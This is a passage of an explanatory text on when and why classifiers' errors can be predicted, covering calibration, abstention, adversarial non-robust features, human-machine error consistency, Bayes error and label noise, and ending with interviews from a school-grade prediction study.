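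Holding back cases to look for such regions leaves fewer for training. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) reports that Hansen and colleagues found that, on some benchmarks, models with only ordinary calibration were better multicalibrated than models whose developers had set aside part of the data for a separate correction.

Conditions can change after training, as they did when the face classifier was applied to a more varied group of people. An observer may also have information that the algorithm never received. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) reports that in an X-ray task, physicians' judgement could improve on the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30 percent of patients.

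With more than two classes, knowing that an answer is probably wrong may not be enough to correct it. Suppose a classifier chooses among four options and is wrong 70 percent of the time in some region. If the other three options are equally likely, each is right about 23 percent of the time, so the classifier's choice, which is right 30 percent of the time, is still the best available. Even a perfectly trained classifier would keep giving the same answers there, and an observer who guessed "wrong" every time would be right 70 percent of the time.

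A related difficulty with boosting is that the most direct version of AdaBoost for many classes requires rules that are at least 50 percent accurate on the reweighted cases, even though random guessing among four classes is right only 25 percent of the time. Freund and Schapire describe later versions that avoid this requirement by turning the problem into two-way questions, such as whether a handwritten digit is a 4 or a 9.

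### Confidence scores and abstention

Many classifiers estimate their own chance of error. The usual confidence score is the probability the classifier assigns to the chosen class, so a score of 0.9 implies a 10 percent chance of error. A system can abstain when the score is below a threshold and pass the case to a person. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers.

With the ideal ranking, a classifier makes no mistakes until its coverage, c, exceeds its overall accuracy, a. Beyond that point, its accuracy on the cases it answers is at most a/c. A classifier that is 80 percent accurate overall and answers 90 percent of cases can therefore be right on at most 88.9 percent of its answers.

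Rabanser and Papernot show that the shortfall from this ideal is at most the sum of five terms: noise in the outcome, a model that is too limited, scores that rank cases in the wrong order, chance variation from a finite sample, and practical problems such as incomplete training or changed conditions. In their tests, more flexible networks came closer to the ideal, and accuracy fell further below it when labels were noisier.

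Averaging five networks reduced the shortfall most in the photograph tests but did not eliminate it. With small networks, the combined confidence was within about 1.9 percentage points of the accuracy, but the accuracy of the answers, averaged over all levels of coverage, was 6.5 points below the ideal. Some recalibration methods even damage the ranking. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with a single value, so if 0.81 and 0.89 both become 0.85, the system can no longer use the scores to decide which case to pass on first.

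On multiple-choice questions, a language model's probabilities for the options can serve as confidence scores. In Khan and T's 2026 tests on a small language model, these scores separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of about 0.7. The scores therefore help in deciding which answers to check first, but many wrong answers still receive high scores.

### Models that predict another model's errors

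A developer can also train a second model on past cases to predict the first model's errors. The second model is useful only if it predicts those errors better than the first model's own probabilities do. If loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, a predicted probability of p implies an average loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 90 percent and 0.25 at 50 percent.

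Gollakota and colleagues define the second model's advantage as how much it reduces the squared error of this estimate. They prove that an advantage of A reveals a multicalibration failure of at least A/2 in the first model, which a developer can use to improve that model's predictions. A second model with the same information is therefore most successful when the first has a fixable fault.

They tested this on data about credit default and bank marketing, using six kinds of classifier and four kinds of error-predicting model. The error-predicting models had a clear advantage over naive Bayes classifiers and support vector machines, which tend to be poorly calibrated. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, the advantage was negligible, even within the 13 or 15 subgroups the researchers examined in each dataset. The errors of those three could still be forecast, but their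 own probabilities already contained nearly everything the error-predicting models could find.

Some neural networks have two outputs, one for the prediction and one for its expected loss. By the same theorem, either the second output estimates the loss little better than the model's own probabilities do, or the prediction could be better. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a second output may still improve training by exposing the kinds of input on which the model predicts poorly. It can also help in tasks such as tracing the outline of an object in a picture, where the main output may not include an estimate of its own loss.

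### Forecasts on new kinds of input

Confidence scores and error-predicting models both rely on past cases, so they can fail when conditions change. Rabanser and Papernot tested confidence scores on photographs with increasingly severe artificial damage, and on a cancer-detection task whose test images came from a different hospital system. As the changes became more severe, accuracy fell further below the ideal for the share of cases the classifiers answered. Abstaining no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones, and the classifiers were increasingly wrong even when they were confident.

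A model can stay calibrated through some changes in the data. If a hospital starts to see more elderly patients, a model calibrated separately for the elderly and for everyone else remains calibrated, as long as the patients in each group are like the earlier patients in that group. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* lists robustness to changes in the data among the uses of multicalibration.

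Another change that a doctor can correct for is a disease becoming rarer or more common while the patients who have it look the same as before. Patrone and Kearsley point out that the share of each class can vary independently of how its members look. Suppose a model comes from a hospital where 20 percent of patients had a disease, and it gives someone a probability of 50 percent. In a clinic where only 5 percent have the disease, the odds must be multiplied by

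(0.05/0.95) ÷ (0.20/0.80) ≈ 0.21,

which lowers the probability to about 17 percent. A doctor who knows both shares can make this correction without retraining the model.

Neither remedy is enough if the inputs themselves look different, as they did in the damaged photographs. Someone then has to label cases from the new setting to find out where the classifier fails. For the face classifier, 855 pictures were enough to remove more than half of the errors.

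## Differences between what the model and the person can tell apart

Even when a classifier fails by a fixed rule, a person can predict its failures only if she can tell apart the cases that the rule separates. She may rely on different features than the classifier does, and this representation mismatch is another suggested reason why errors look scattered.

A model and a person may tell different things apart because one has information the other lacks, as when a doctor talks to a patient but the classifier has only the record. They may also have the same input but rely on different properties of it. A person might recognise a cat in a photograph by its outline, and a network by the texture of its fur. A hospital can fix the first problem by adding the missing information to the record. More information won't help someone who already has every pixel of a photograph but cannot see the pattern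 the network uses.

### How a fixed rule can look like chance

In the Marvin game, accepting a right recommendation earns 4 cents and accepting a wrong one costs 16. Suppose a fifth of the objects are darker than the rest by one brightness level out of 256, and Marvin is wrong about all of these and right about all the others. The player cannot see the difference, so for her every object has a 20 percent chance of a wrong recommendation, whatever its shape or colour. She therefore earns nothing on average by accepting, however long she plays.

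If the game showed each object's brightness as a number, she could learn the rule. She would press "compute" for the dark objects, accept the rest and earn 320 cents per 100 objects, even though Marvin would make the same errors as before.

A player can recover part of the loss by using a visible feature that often accompanies the hidden one. Suppose 30 of every 100 objects are squares, including 15 of the 20 dark objects. Marvin is then wrong about half of the squares and 7 percent of the other shapes. A player who computes every square and accepts the rest earns 65 × 4 − 5 × 16 = 180 cents. The errors therefore look less random to her when the visible features are more strongly correlated with the hidden ones.

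A model's errors can be easier to predict when the person can tell apart cases that the model does not. This was true for the doctor, who could see blood pressure when the classifier had learnt only the age rule.

### Patterns in images that people cannot see

For years, the hardest case of mismatch was the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice, so both versions look the same to her, but the classifier gets only the original right.

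In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced classifiers' vulnerability to adversarial examples to non-robust features. These are patterns that predict the class well, but people cannot make sense of them and a small change to the picture can reverse them.

A made-up example shows how a pattern can be useful, brittle and invisible. Suppose a picture has 100,000 pixels, each with 256 possible brightness levels. A model adds up the brightness of half the pixels, scattered over the picture, and subtracts the brightness of the other half. In pictures of cats, the added pixels are on average 0.2 levels brighter than in pictures of dogs, and the subtracted ones are 0.2 levels darker. Nobody could see this, but it makes the model's total 20,000 higher on average for cats. If each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation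 of 30 levels, the total has a standard deviation of about 9,500. A threshold halfway between the two averages then gives the right answer about 85 percent of the time.

An attacker who shifts every pixel by one level toward the wrong answer changes the total by 100,000, which reverses almost every answer. Pixels in real pictures are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

The main evidence for non-robust features came from training networks on pictures whose labels look wrong. Each was an adversarial example labeled with the answer it was designed to produce, so a picture of a dog altered to be classified as a cat was labeled "cat". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) explains that networks trained only on these pictures still classified ordinary new pictures well, so the alterations must have contained something also found in pictures of real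 cats. Removing non-robust features from the training pictures made networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Restricting a network to features that people can see may therefore make it less accurate.

Networks can also use these patterns in unaltered pictures. In the made-up example, the total falls on the wrong side of the threshold for about 15 percent of ordinary pictures. Someone who looked at those pictures would see normal cats and dogs and no reason for the errors.

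Later researchers disputed parts of this account. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges it in its title, though the paper too describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that only some adversarial examples exploit non-robust features. It calls the others adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of a particular set of network weights.

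Networks with different designs and training sets can learn the same non-robust features, so a second network might help predict where the first will fail. It would be less useful for finding a blind spot that only the first network has.

People may also be able to notice these patterns to some degree. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels well above chance, using adversarial images made in two different ways.

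### Features that people see but overlook

A person may also see a feature without realising that the classifier depends on it. A network that has learnt to recognise cows by the grass around them will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A user can see the grass, but will not expect this error if they think the network relies on the cow itself.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people object when an AI relies on an irrelevant feature. They showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks and a simulated AI's decision about whether each situation was dangerous. They explained each decision with five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI similarly. If the trespassers in all five were as close to the tracks as the one in the original, the AI had used distance; if the distances varied, it had not. Participants then rated the AI's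 performance from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Average rating when all five pictures matched the original | Average rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| The person's action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The background had no bearing on the danger, so an AI that relied on it might fail at another location. Participants had watched a video warning that explanations too similar to the original picture could be a sign of this problem. They should therefore have rated the AI lower when the background stayed the same, but they rated it slightly higher, and the difference was not statistically significant. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated the AI at least 5 points higher when the background varied, while 14 preferred it to stay the same and 40 showed no clear preference.

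When the distances varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background matched. They rated the AI higher for using an irrelevant feature in exactly the cases where it had ignored the most important one.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have ignored the background because they answered an easier question, whether the features on the screen mattered to the danger. The participants were also novices, and they rated the AI without having to predict its errors. Some might have foreseen trouble at a new location if asked. But a user who ignores the background when judging an AI has little reason to become more careful when the background changes.

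### What people can tell apart and a model cannot

People can also notice differences that a model misses, even when the model is more accurate. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) give an example in which an outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus some noise. An algorithm is given only X but uses it precisely. An expert sees both quantities but notices only whether each is positive or negative. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, but the expert's prediction contains information about U that no algorithm could get from X alone.

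To test whether an expert knows something that patients' records leave out, researchers pair patients whose records are identical or nearly so. They toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the expert's two predictions, and repeat this many times. If the expert knows nothing beyond the records, her real predictions should do no better than the swapped ones. The researchers applied the test to emergency doctors who decide whether to admit patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. They found that the doctors used information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors.

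Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, sorted 2,893 of these patients into 669 groups whose members had the same values for all nine of the score's inputs. Within these groups, the doctors' decisions still seemed to help predict who would suffer an adverse event. The evidence is only suggestive, because most groups contained only a few patients.

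Exact matches are even rarer in data such as X-rays. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur and colleagues therefore treat cases as alike if no available model can sort them usefully. Let F be the class of models that a developer might use and Y the outcome. A set of inputs S is α-indistinguishable if

|Cov(f(X), Y | X ∈ S)| ≤ α for every model f in F.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. For yes-or-no answers, it is the share of cases in which both are "yes", minus the share expected if they were unrelated. Suppose half the patients in S are ill and a model answers "ill" for half of them. If 25 of every 100 patients are ill and also get that answer, the covariance is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0, and the model is no help in finding the ill patients within S. If the number is 35, the covariance is 0.10. When α is small, every model in the class is nearly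 useless for finding the ill patients within S, although a model may still correctly estimate that half the patients in S are ill.

The main theorem shows how much an expert can add. A developer divides all inputs into such sets, which is a form of multicalibration. Within each set, the developer fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement, Ŷ. The average squared error of that line is lower than that of every model in the class by at least

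4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α,

where the covariance is the one within the set. Suppose that α is 0 and that a doctor's judgement has a covariance of 0.10 with the illness. The best any model can do is to give every patient a probability of 50 percent, for a squared error of 0.25. With the doctor's judgement, the line gives 70 percent to the half she calls ill and 30 percent to the rest. The squared error falls to 0.21, and the improvement of 0.04 is exactly 4 × 0.10². If her judgement had been unrelated to the illness, the line would have ignored it.

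### Radiologists and eight algorithms

The researchers tried this on chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms from a public competition. The algorithms and three radiologists had to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung, in 500 images. Overall, the radiologists and the algorithms did not differ significantly.

All eight algorithms predicted a collapsed lung for 148 of the pictures, or 29.6 percent. Their predictions did not vary within this set, so their covariance with the truth was zero. The radiologists could still tell some of these patients apart, so Alur and colleagues conclude that human judgement could improve the predictions for this group.

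The radiologists would not necessarily have made many fewer mistakes than the algorithms. The percentages in the study imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106. Replacing the algorithms' answers with hers would have removed 18 errors and added 17.

Her judgement is more useful for predicting where the algorithms were likely to be wrong. They were wrong for 24 of the 113 patients on whom she agreed with them (21 percent) and for 18 of the 35 on whom she disagreed (51 percent). A hospital that could afford a second scan for only some of these patients would do best to start with those 35.

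The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they must have used the images differently from the model. However, part of their advantage may be an artefact, because the "true" answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists. If radiologists share habits, including bad ones, those habits would be scored as knowledge. The pattern also appeared for two of the four other conditions in the study, which had too little data to tell for the remaining two.

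In another test, people looked at photographs of groups that had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed which groups had succeeded. The best set of participants was right 67.3 percent of the time. A model given 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people, was right 72.2 percent of the time. Among groups that the model scored similarly, people's guesses still helped predict which had succeeded. This may be partly because people saw the whole photograph and the model had only the 33 features.

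### Error consistency

A simpler way to compare a person with a classifier is to ask how often they fail on the same cases. Error consistency, which Geirhos and colleagues proposed in 2020, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two classifiers agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong, and one of the classifiers can be a person. Expected agreement is what one would see if their errors were unrelated. If both are 90 percent accurate, they should both be right on 81 percent of cases and both wrong on 1 percent, so expected agreement is 82 percent. If they actually agree on 88 percent, then

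κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33.

A value of 1 means that they always fail together, and 0 means that they fail together only as often as chance would suggest.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the share of answers that one classifier copies from another, assuming that the two are equally accurate and that the first gives the rest of its answers independently. In the example, that share is a third, so when one classifier is wrong, the other is wrong with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.10 = 40 percent, four times its usual error rate. If a person somehow knew which cases she would get wrong, she would find 40 percent of the classifier's errors among them.

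A difference in accuracy limits how high κ can go. Suppose one classifier is 90 percent accurate, the other is 60 percent accurate, and the worse one makes every error the better one makes. They are both right or both wrong on 70 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent expected by chance, so κ is only 0.29. A low κ may therefore reflect a difference in accuracy more than a difference in the features the classifiers use.

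Error consistency is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues calculate that with 400 pictures the 95 percent confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a widely used set of tests. When they recalculated the results of those tests for 52 models, people agreed with each other more than with the machines, but every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures for each classifier and an accuracy of about 75 percent.

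### Errors on distorted pictures

People and models both make few errors on clear pictures, so researchers often compare them on distorted ones. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 models with people on 16 kinds of object, using 14 sets of pictures with distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast.

Blur and noise have no obvious common scale, so Xu and colleagues measured how far each distortion lowered people's accuracy, relative to how much that accuracy varied on undistorted pictures. They then used a statistical procedure to sort the conditions into four levels of difficulty, called reference, near, far and extreme. At the extreme level, people did no better than guessing among the 16 kinds, so the researchers left it out when they ranked the models.

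The comparison covered three families of model. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbouring patches of an image, vision transformers relate patches across the whole image, and vision-language models learn from images together with text. Each model's score combined error consistency with a measure of whether the model gave the same wrong answer as people, both relative to how well people agreed with each other.

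At the near level, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. At the far level, vision transformers' errors were about as human-like as those of vision-language models, and convolutional networks' errors were less so. Under the strongest of these blurs and noises, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. A driver who could roughly predict such a network's mistakes in light fog might not be able to predict them in thick fog.

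No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues conclude that one person's mistake on a picture predicts another person's response better than it predicts any model's. Only four people saw each condition. The model families differ in training data as well as design, so the cause of the differences between them is unclear. Klein and colleagues found it hard to rank individual models using the same collection of human answers, which is a reason to trust the comparison between families more than the exact order of the models.

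In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023) found a similar divide with ordinary small photographs. They compared three sets of human labels with 13 ways of training a network. All the networks were more accurate than the people, and they tended to make the same mistakes as each other, even when they had learnt from different people's labels or had different designs.

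In a comparison of which pictures were hard for people and for networks, a network's confidence was a poor guide to whether people would label a picture correctly. But the pictures that people spent longest on, or disagreed about most, were also harder for the networks. A person's sense of difficulty is therefore some guide to where a network will fail, though it will not help her predict errors on pictures she finds easy.

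### Making models see more as people do

Models' errors might be easier to predict if models relied on the same features as people. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports tests of programs that generate images from text. To classify a photograph, the program adds noise to it, tries to restore it once for each possible label, and chooses the label that gives the closest match to the original. When an object's shape and texture conflicted, Imagen, one of these programs, classified by shape in 99 percent of its decisions, compared with 96 percent for people. Most ordinary classifiers classified by texture.

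Imagen's error consistency with people was 0.31, the highest on record at the time. A large vision transformer scored 0.26, although it was more accurate, at 80 percent against Imagen's 71. But even Imagen was much less consistent with people than people are with each other, so using shape as people do was not enough to give it the same pattern of errors. *LAION-C* (2025), which tests more recent models on a new set of distortions, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45.

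Other researchers train models directly on human judgements of which things are alike. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 *Nature* paper by Muttenthaler and others as evidence that this training makes models more robust.

Some kinds of similarity between a model and people may help people understand the model more than others. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no significant relation between how interpretable a model's features were and how much the model and people focused on the same parts of a picture. It suggests that organising features around the same broad categories as people matters more than matching people on fine visual detail.

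### What a partner can correct

Some errors look absurd to people, and a developer may want to remove those first. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, call confusing two breeds of dog a human-like error and mistaking a dog for a cat a non-human error. Their network made 4,280 errors in naming 37 breeds, and 1,843 of these confused a cat with a dog. They added two small models that used the network's probabilities to flag suspected errors of this kind and switch the answer to the most likely breed of the other species. This reduced confusions between cats and dogs by about 8 percent. In pictures of skin lesions, the same method reduced confusions between benign and malignant by 34 percent.

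Such corrections are possible because the network had learnt to name breeds, not species. If it gives one breed of cat a probability of 30 percent and spreads the other 70 percent over several breeds of dog, it answers with the cat breed even though the animal is probably a dog. In the medical tests, "non-human" describes how serious an error is, not who would make it. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that doctors also mistake malignant lesions for benign ones.

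The more a classifier fails as people do, the less a human partner can correct. If both have accuracy a, the share of cases that only the classifier gets wrong is

a(1 − a)(1 − κ).

Suppose the model and the person are each 90 percent accurate, and κ measures how much their errors overlap beyond chance. The model is wrong and the person is right in 9 cases out of 100 when κ is 0, 6 when it is 0.33 and none when it is 1. When κ is 1, the person may sense that a case the model gets wrong is difficult, but she would get it wrong too.

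*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured this potential for language models, on items from areas such as deceptive alignment and bias. Groups of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time and the AI 65.3 percent. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between the models Sonnet and Gemini. Someone who could always choose the better of two answers would reach 78 to 79 percent with a human group and a model, but only 74.9 percent with the two models. These figures are upper limits. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that the more the person's and the AI's information overlaps, the narrower the range of AI ability at which the two together can do better than either alone.

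An AI that makes different errors from a person helps her only if she takes its advice. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models a person who keeps her own answer when she is confident. When she is unsure, she accepts the AI's advice with a probability equal to how often it agrees with her in the cases where she is confident. Suppose she is right in half of the cases where she is unsure, and the AI is right in 80 percent of them. If the AI agrees with her in 90 percent of the confident cases, her accuracy when unsure rises to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 percent. If it agrees in only 40 percent of them, her accuracy when unsure is 62 percent, even though the AI's advice is just as accurate.

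One study simulated people classifying pictures of dog breeds and everyday objects, based on real people's answers and confidence. The simulated people were right 65.1 percent of the time on their own. One AI had learnt to match them where they were confident, and another had learnt to be right where they were unsure. Alone, the two AIs were almost equally accurate, at 61.7 and 61.0 percent. When the simulated people were paired with the first AI, their accuracy fell to 60.7 percent, but with the second it rose to 70.0 percent.

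A system that showed the advice of whichever of the two AIs was more confident raised the simulated people's accuracy to 75.1 percent. The system alone was right 82.6 percent of the time, so they lost accuracy by overruling it. All these results depend on the assumed rule for when people accept advice, which the simulation did not test.

Whether human-like errors are an advantage also depends on what the user can do when she suspects one. A radiologist who can order another scan, like a Marvin player who can press "compute", only needs to predict when the classifier will be wrong. A user who can rely only on her own judgement is better off with a classifier that makes its mistakes on cases she would get right.

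## Noise in the outcome itself

A doctor and a classifier that use the same features may both fail to predict an outcome, because the features may not determine it. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and 30 of them return to hospital within 30 days. A classifier makes the fewest errors by predicting that all 100 will stay home, which is wrong for 30 of them. If it instead picked 30 patients at random and predicted that only they would return, it would make about 42 errors, because about 21 of those 30 would stay home and about 21 of the other 70 would return. Since the records are identical, a doctor who has only those records can't tell which predictions are wrong.

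This variation among identical cases is outcome noise. It sets a minimum error rate, the Bayes error, for every classifier that uses those features. Let p be the probability of the outcome given the features. The best prediction for each case is the more likely answer, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p). With two classes, as *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) explains, the Bayes error is the average of this quantity over all cases:

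R* = E[min(p, 1 − p)].

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, give the Bayes error for more than two classes as the average, over all inputs, of 1 minus the probability of the most likely class. If a blurred picture could show any of four animals, with probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the best guess is wrong 60 percent of the time.

The Bayes error can combine cases with very different risks. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, 500 have a 10 percent chance of returning, 300 have a 30 percent chance and 200 have a 50 percent chance. The best classifier would misclassify about 50 + 90 + 100 = 240 of them, so the Bayes error is 24 percent. About 100 of these errors are among the 200 patients with a 50 percent chance, so a doctor should check those patients first.

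The Bayes error can be low even when the features are uninformative. If every patient has a 5 percent chance of dying, whatever the record contains, a classifier that always predicts survival reaches the Bayes error of 5 percent but misses every death. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) notes that researchers often prefer other measures for outcomes this rare, such as the balanced error rate, which averages the error rates of the two classes. This classifier's balanced error rate is 50 percent, the same as it would get by guessing.

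More patients with the same record would let the hospital estimate the 30 percent more precisely, but its classifier would still make 30 errors per 100. Measuring something new about each patient can reduce the errors, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. Suppose 40 of the 100 patients live alone, and 28 of these return, compared with 2 of the other 60. A classifier given this information makes 12 errors among those who live alone and 2 among the rest, for a total of 14 instead of 30.

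A new feature can also make errors easier to predict without preventing any. If 22 of the 50 patients who live alone return, compared with 8 of the other 50, the best prediction for every patient is still that they will stay home, and it is still wrong 30 times. But the doctor now knows that the error rate is 44 percent for patients who live alone and 16 percent for the others.

### Wrong labels

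A classifier can also seem to make errors because the recorded answer is wrong, which is called label noise. If a patient returns to a different hospital, for example, the first hospital's records may show that he stayed home. Unlike outcome noise, label noise disappears if someone corrects the records.

Wrong labels and real randomness in the outcome look the same on a test set. Suppose 100 identical patients all stay home, but 5 are mislabeled as having returned. A classifier that predicts that everyone will stay home is always right, yet it scores 95 percent. If 30 of the patients really return and 5 percent of all labels are wrong, the records show about 28.5 + 3.5 = 32 returns. The best classifier still predicts that everyone will stay home, so it appears to make about 32 errors instead of 30. The difference matters to a doctor deciding whether to override a prediction, because she should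 accept the prediction where only the label is wrong.

The two kinds of noise are harder to separate in photographs. Zhang and Sun report that when people relabelled pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as cats and lorries, more than a third received uncertain labels. Some of this disagreement may come from detail lost in photography or compression, which no annotator can recover, and some from careless clicks, which a second look would correct. Zhang and Sun at one point describe Bayes error as unavoidable inaccuracy in collecting or labelling data, which covers both.

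Rabanser and Papernot recommend collecting several labels for every picture to estimate how much people disagree, and searching for labels that are probably mistakes so that people can redo them.

### Estimating the Bayes error

An estimate of the Bayes error helps a developer decide whether to keep improving a classifier. If the classifier is wrong 35 percent of the time and the Bayes error is 33 percent, a better algorithm can reduce the error by at most 2 percentage points. If the Bayes error is 10 percent, most of the errors are avoidable with the features the developer already has.

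*Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes estimating the Bayes error directly, without a classifier. The average of min(p, 1 − p) over a sample is an unbiased estimate if the true p is known for each case. Researchers rarely know p, so they usually replace it with the share of annotators who chose a label. Even a heavily annotated version of CIFAR-10 has only about 50 labels for each picture.

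With few annotators, this method underestimates the Bayes error. Suppose 30 percent of people would call a certain comment rude. Three annotators will all agree 37 percent of the time, and the estimate is then zero. The rest of the time, one of them disagrees with the other two, and the estimate is one third. The average estimate is therefore 0.63 × 1/3 = 21 percent instead of 30. With 50 annotators it would be almost exactly 30 percent, although for a comment that divides people evenly it would still be about 44 percent instead of 50.

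*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) finds this bias in GoEmotions, a collection of 57,828 texts with an average of 3.4 annotators each. The minimum error rate for deciding whether a text expresses a given emotion was 3.7 percent by one corrected estimate, while another method gave a range that reached 11.2 percent. A developer whose classifier was wrong 8 percent of the time couldn't tell from these figures whether it could improve.

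Disagreement among annotators may also overstate the Bayes error, because it reflects only what people can see. A network that uses pixel patterns that people don't notice could have an error rate below an estimate based on human labels.

Annotators can't help with readmission, because each hospital stay has only one outcome. Researchers can instead compare each patient with the most similar one in the data. If the two are truly alike and 30 percent of such patients return, their outcomes differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 percent. Cover and Hart used this reasoning in 1967 to show that, with unlimited data, an error rate of r for the method of copying the nearest case implies a Bayes error of at least

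(1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

and at most r. For r = 0.42, the Bayes error is therefore between 30 and 42 percent.

*ProbabilityBench* (2026) notes that these bounds assume unlimited data and are not confidence intervals for a finite sample. With a few thousand features and about a thousand patients, the nearest case may not be very similar, and at worst it predicts the outcome no better than a patient chosen at random. The method would then give r = 0.42 and a "minimum" Bayes error of 30 percent even if the records fully determined who would return.

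*ProbabilityBench* avoids the problem by using artificial tasks in which the exact probabilities are known, including one on credit risk. It also distinguishes a classifier's expected accuracy from its score on one set of outcomes. The Bayes error limits only the expected accuracy, so a score can exceed the limit by chance. If ten patients each have a 30 percent chance of returning, the best classifier will get seven right on average, but eight or more right 38 percent of the time. On a large test set, a score well above the limit suggests that the estimate of the limit is wrong or that the test cases were in the model's training data.

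### Predicting school grades

In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) examined why predictions about people's lives are so often wrong. They studied predictions of a child's average school grade at age 15, on a scale from 1 to 4. Because the grade is a number, not a class, they measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual grade.

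They call people observationally identical if they have the same values on every feature. For a model f, features X and outcome Y, the average squared error on new cases splits into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²].

The irreducible error, E[Var(Y | X)], is how much outcomes vary among people who look identical in the data. The learning error is how far the model's predictions are from those people's average outcome, and it includes approximation and estimation error. Suppose three children who look identical in the data have grades of 2, 3 and 4, and a model predicts 2.5 for each. The average squared error is 0.92. Of this, 0.67 comes from the spread of the grades around their average of 3, and 0.25 comes from the prediction being half a grade below that average.

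The same formula works for a yes-or-no outcome scored 1 or 0, but learning error affects the classifier's answers only if it pushes an estimate across the threshold. For patients with a 30 percent chance of returning, the irreducible squared error is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that estimates 45 percent adds some learning error but still makes the best prediction, that none of them will return, and is wrong about 30 percent of them. A model that estimates 55 percent predicts that they will all return and is wrong about 70 percent.

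The data came from the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of families who had a child in 20 large American cities around 2000. It recorded 12,942 features between the child's birth and age 9, including family income, the parents' relationship and teachers' reports. In an open competition, researchers received these features and the grades of 2,121 children, and tried to predict the grades of other children.

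The best model had an R² of 0.19 on the held-out children, where 0 means doing no better than predicting the training average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Its squared error was 19 percent lower than that of predicting the average, which makes its typical error only about 10 percent smaller. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that 160 teams predicted six outcomes, and that the best models did only slightly better than a simple benchmark on all six.

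The size of the errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique it used. This doesn't show that anyone could tell in advance which families would be hard to predict. If every model predicts something close to the average, they will all be badly wrong about children with unusual grades, even if nobody can identify those children beforehand.

### What the families said

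Lundberg and colleagues then interviewed 40 of the families, speaking to 73 people in 114 interviews. They chose many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted, and some whose grades were close to the prediction. The main interviewer in each case did not know the child's actual or predicted grades. The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error.

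Some features could not be measured because they involved events that happened after the last survey. Bella had a stable childhood, but her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles usually did well at an online school while working in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term for which the model predicted his grade, he worked in the basement and often played video games. The model predicted 3.15 and he reported 1.75. After his mother banned him from the basement, his grades recovered.

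The survey did not measure some other features, although it could have asked about them. When Lola was young, her mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbour got Lola ready for school each morning and her grandparents helped her enrol in a better school. Her grade was 3.75, higher than the predicted 3.04.

The survey also measured some features imperfectly. At age 9, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four options. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her answer gave the model no way to distinguish her from other children who chose it. The model predicted a grade of 2.71, but her actual grade was 1.25.

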